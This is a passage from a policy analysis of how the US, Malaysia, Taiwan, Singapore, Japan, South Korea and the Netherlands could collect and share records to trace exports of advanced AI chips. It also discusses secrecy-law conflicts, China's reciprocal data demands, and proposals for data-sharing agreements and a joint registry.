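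Washington could supply only part of such a list from its own files, because they cover few sales to Malaysia before 19 November 2026. To find out who received the older machines, BIS would have to question Nvidia and then the server makers it supplied, many of them in Taiwan. It would also have to decide whether to show Malaysia the names of companies it was secretly investigating.

Malaysia's cooperation has political limits. On the day Johari asked for the list, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told Parliament that his government would not accept conditions preventing China or other countries from investing and producing chips in Malaysia, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*. His statement suggests that Malaysia would resist a system meant to discourage Chinese investment in general, though it leaves room for sharing data about smuggling.

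### What five other governments could demand and share

Taiwan, Singapore, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands can all demand records of controlled exports from companies on their territory. None appears to have used this power to compile a full record of AI chip sales for another government, so the last column of the table is a reading of their laws rather than a description of current practice.

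| Government | Most useful records on its territory | What it could probably share |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Wafer orders, packaging output, server deliveries | Export records for a particular investigation |
| Singapore | Distributors' invoices, transit papers | Evidence of conduct that is also a crime in Singapore |
| Japan | Sales of chipmaking equipment and materials | Customs information, if the recipient offers secrecy and similar help |
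| South Korea | Deliveries of high-bandwidth memory | Industry totals, and company details with consent |
| Netherlands | Sales and servicing of lithography machines | Export-control information, subject to secrecy rules |

**Taiwan** holds the most valuable records, because TSMC, several packaging firms and many server makers are based there. Its Foreign Trade Act lets the government require importers and exporters to supply business documents and send officials to inspect them. People who obtain commercially sensitive trade documents through their work must keep them secret, except for official use. That exception might allow Taiwan to help with an American investigation, but it is a weak basis for handing over every customer's orders each month. Taiwan and the United States have no formal diplomatic relations, so they would have to make any agreement through the offices that serve as their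 unofficial embassies.

Singapore can demand documents and search premises under its strategic-goods and customs laws. It can also collect evidence for a foreign criminal case, but normally only if the same conduct would be a crime in Singapore. A breach of American export rules might not meet that condition, but lying to a supplier about where servers are going could. In 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over alleged lies of this kind. A minister told Parliament that year that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expected companies to obey the ones that applied to them.

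**Japan** has strong powers over exports but weaker ones over ordinary supply data. Its foreign-exchange and trade law lets officials demand reports and inspect companies. The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 also lets ministers ask companies about production, purchases and stocks of critical goods, including chips, but companies are only required to try to answer. Japanese customs can give information to a foreign customs authority that promises secrecy and similar help in return. The other country generally can't use that information as evidence in a criminal case without a separate request.

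South Korea could provide an independent check on production. Each H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 5 million stacks from Korean companies would be enough for at most a million of those chips. Korean officials can demand records about strategic goods, but they generally can't reveal a company's business secrets without its consent. Another law protects important industrial technology, and Allen and Goldston cite an industry report that South Korea had often used it to stop transfers of technology to China. Under that law, a company might need permission to give BIS details of its manufacturing process, but probably not to give it a count of memory stacks.

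**The Netherlands** can learn little about individual AI chips but a good deal about the factories that make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers. Dutch inspectors can demand business records, and EU export-control law lets national authorities exchange information with other countries. ASML's sales and service records could help the US government estimate how many wafers a Chinese factory can process.

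Some of these governments already exchange export-control information through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than 40 countries that agrees on lists of sensitive goods. The United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands belong to it, but Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia don't. Members' routine exchanges cover goods on the agreed lists, but US controls on AI chips go beyond those lists. Russia is a member and can block changes, so the group is an unlikely place to build a system for tracking chips.

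### Secrecy laws and reciprocal demands

A company that receives a questionnaire from a foreign government may also have a conflicting duty to keep its customers' data confidential. Commercial contracts often allow disclosures "required by law", but a customer could argue that this means only the law of the supplier's own country. An order from the supplier's own government would be a much better defence. If Taiwan and South Korea had ordered their chipmakers to give them the customer data that the companies withheld from Washington in 2021, the two governments could have negotiated with the United States over what to pass on.

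China's Data Security Law of 2021 creates a more serious conflict. It bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement authorities without Chinese approval. A Chinese company could have to choose between losing access to American chips and breaking the law at home. Its subsidiary in Malaysia might be able to answer from files kept there, but could be unable to provide any ownership records held in Beijing.

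Governments that demand foreign companies' data can expect demands in return. On 13 September 2025 China opened an anti-dumping investigation into American analog chips, which process continuous signals such as sound or temperature, and a second investigation into US measures against China's chip industry. Fortune (2025) reports that both came shortly after new additions to the US Entity List.

Bloomberg's *China Seeks Sensitive Data From US Firms in Semiconductor Probe* (2025) reports that China's commerce ministry sent out questionnaires in October asking about suppliers' costs and profits in China and in their home market. The ministry also asked for the names of Chinese customers and details of sales to them, according to Tom's Hardware. The questions seemed aimed at companies such as Texas Instruments and Analog Devices.

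The questionnaires may have been a normal part of an anti-dumping investigation rather than retaliation. Investigators have to compare a company's export prices with its prices or costs at home, and the United States asks Chinese companies similar questions. The 37-day deadline reported by TrendForce matches the World Trade Organization minimum of 30 days from receipt plus a week for delivery. A company that refuses to answer risks a higher duty, because investigators can use whatever other information they have. But the timing suggests trade politics played a part. On 1 November the White House announced that China would end its investigations of American chip companies as part of a wider trade deal.

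China has also imitated the reach of US export controls. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value, but it suspended the rule the following month. Companies applying to buy Chinese rare earths had already complained that officials wanted sensitive details about their production and customers. If Washington required every foreign buyer of an American chip to disclose its customers, Beijing could more easily defend demanding the same of rare earth buyers. American companies would then have to weigh the benefit of better chip data against the harm of revealing their own supply chains.

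### Data-sharing agreements and a joint registry

An information exchange between the United States and Malaysia looks like the easiest remedy to start with. Johari has offered to confirm what is in Malaysian data centres and has asked for the names of buyers. BIS could send Malaysia selected information from its licence files and monthly reports. Malaysian officials could check it against customs entries and data-centre declarations, then tell BIS which machines they couldn't find. BIS could leave out prices and withhold names where disclosure might endanger an investigation.

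US law would probably allow this. Licence files are normally exempt from public disclosure, but giving them to another government in confidence is not publication. The secrecy rules for Section 705 surveys are stricter, so licence and export records would be the better source. Malaysia's law would need a similar clause allowing officials to share operators' declarations with named foreign authorities. Without one, Johari's offer to confirm information might conflict with the confidentiality that operators expect.

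Customs authorities could also make their existing data more useful by adding the same extra digits to their codes to identify AI servers. If Taiwan recorded 500 AI servers leaving for Malaysia and Malaysia recorded 460 arriving, officials would have 40 to look for. Some might still be in transit or have stopped in Singapore, so Singapore's figures would help. This would cost little, but it wouldn't reveal who rented the chips. It would also do nothing about smugglers who declared AI servers as ordinary ones or removed them after a genuine delivery.

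A tax law offers a precedent for broader agreements. In 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, which required foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans. Banks that refused faced a 30 per cent tax on certain payments from the United States. Many banks could not comply without breaking privacy laws at home, so the US government negotiated agreements under which banks in many countries report to their own tax authorities, which pass the information on. The five governments in the table and Malaysia all made some arrangement, though under Japan's and Taiwan's, banks report directly to the US authorities.

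A similar agreement for chips could let a Malaysian data centre report to MITI instead of BIS, with the threat of losing access to chips replacing the 30 per cent tax as the penalty. But governments began exchanging tax data only in 2015, five years after Congress passed the law. Banks are also easier to hold to their duties than shell companies, because banks need a licence and expect to stay in business. Other countries have complained that the United States gives them less tax information than it receives, and they would probably want better terms for chips.

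Washington could use incentives as well as threats. Allen and Goldston note that in December 2024 it extended its controls to some South Korean equipment and memory but left open a future exemption if South Korea adopted equivalent controls. BIS could similarly offer Malaysia fewer licence requirements in return for reliable declarations, inspections and data sharing. It would need to be able to withdraw the benefit if the information proved false.

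A joint registry would go further by combining records from every participating country. If the data were held in one place, each government would have to trust the operator with its companies' secrets, and several would probably have to change their laws. Governments could instead keep their own records and answer limited questions from one another. Interpol's database of lost and stolen passports works partly this way. The country that supplied a record keeps control of it, while a border officer elsewhere can check whether a passport number is listed.

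An investigator who found a server with advanced chips in Shenzhen could send its serial number to every participating government. Taiwan might reply that the server went to a distributor in Singapore, and Singapore might reply that it then went to Malaysia. Malaysia could then check whether a data centre had declared the server and whether anyone had reported it missing. No government would need to share its full customer list.

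Such a registry would be only as reliable as its least careful member. A country competing for data-centre investment might accept false declarations without checking them. China would be unlikely to help trace chips that the United States had forbidden it to buy. Participating governments could still identify the last company in their territory to hold a missing server, and decide whether to prosecute it or stop it from buying more.
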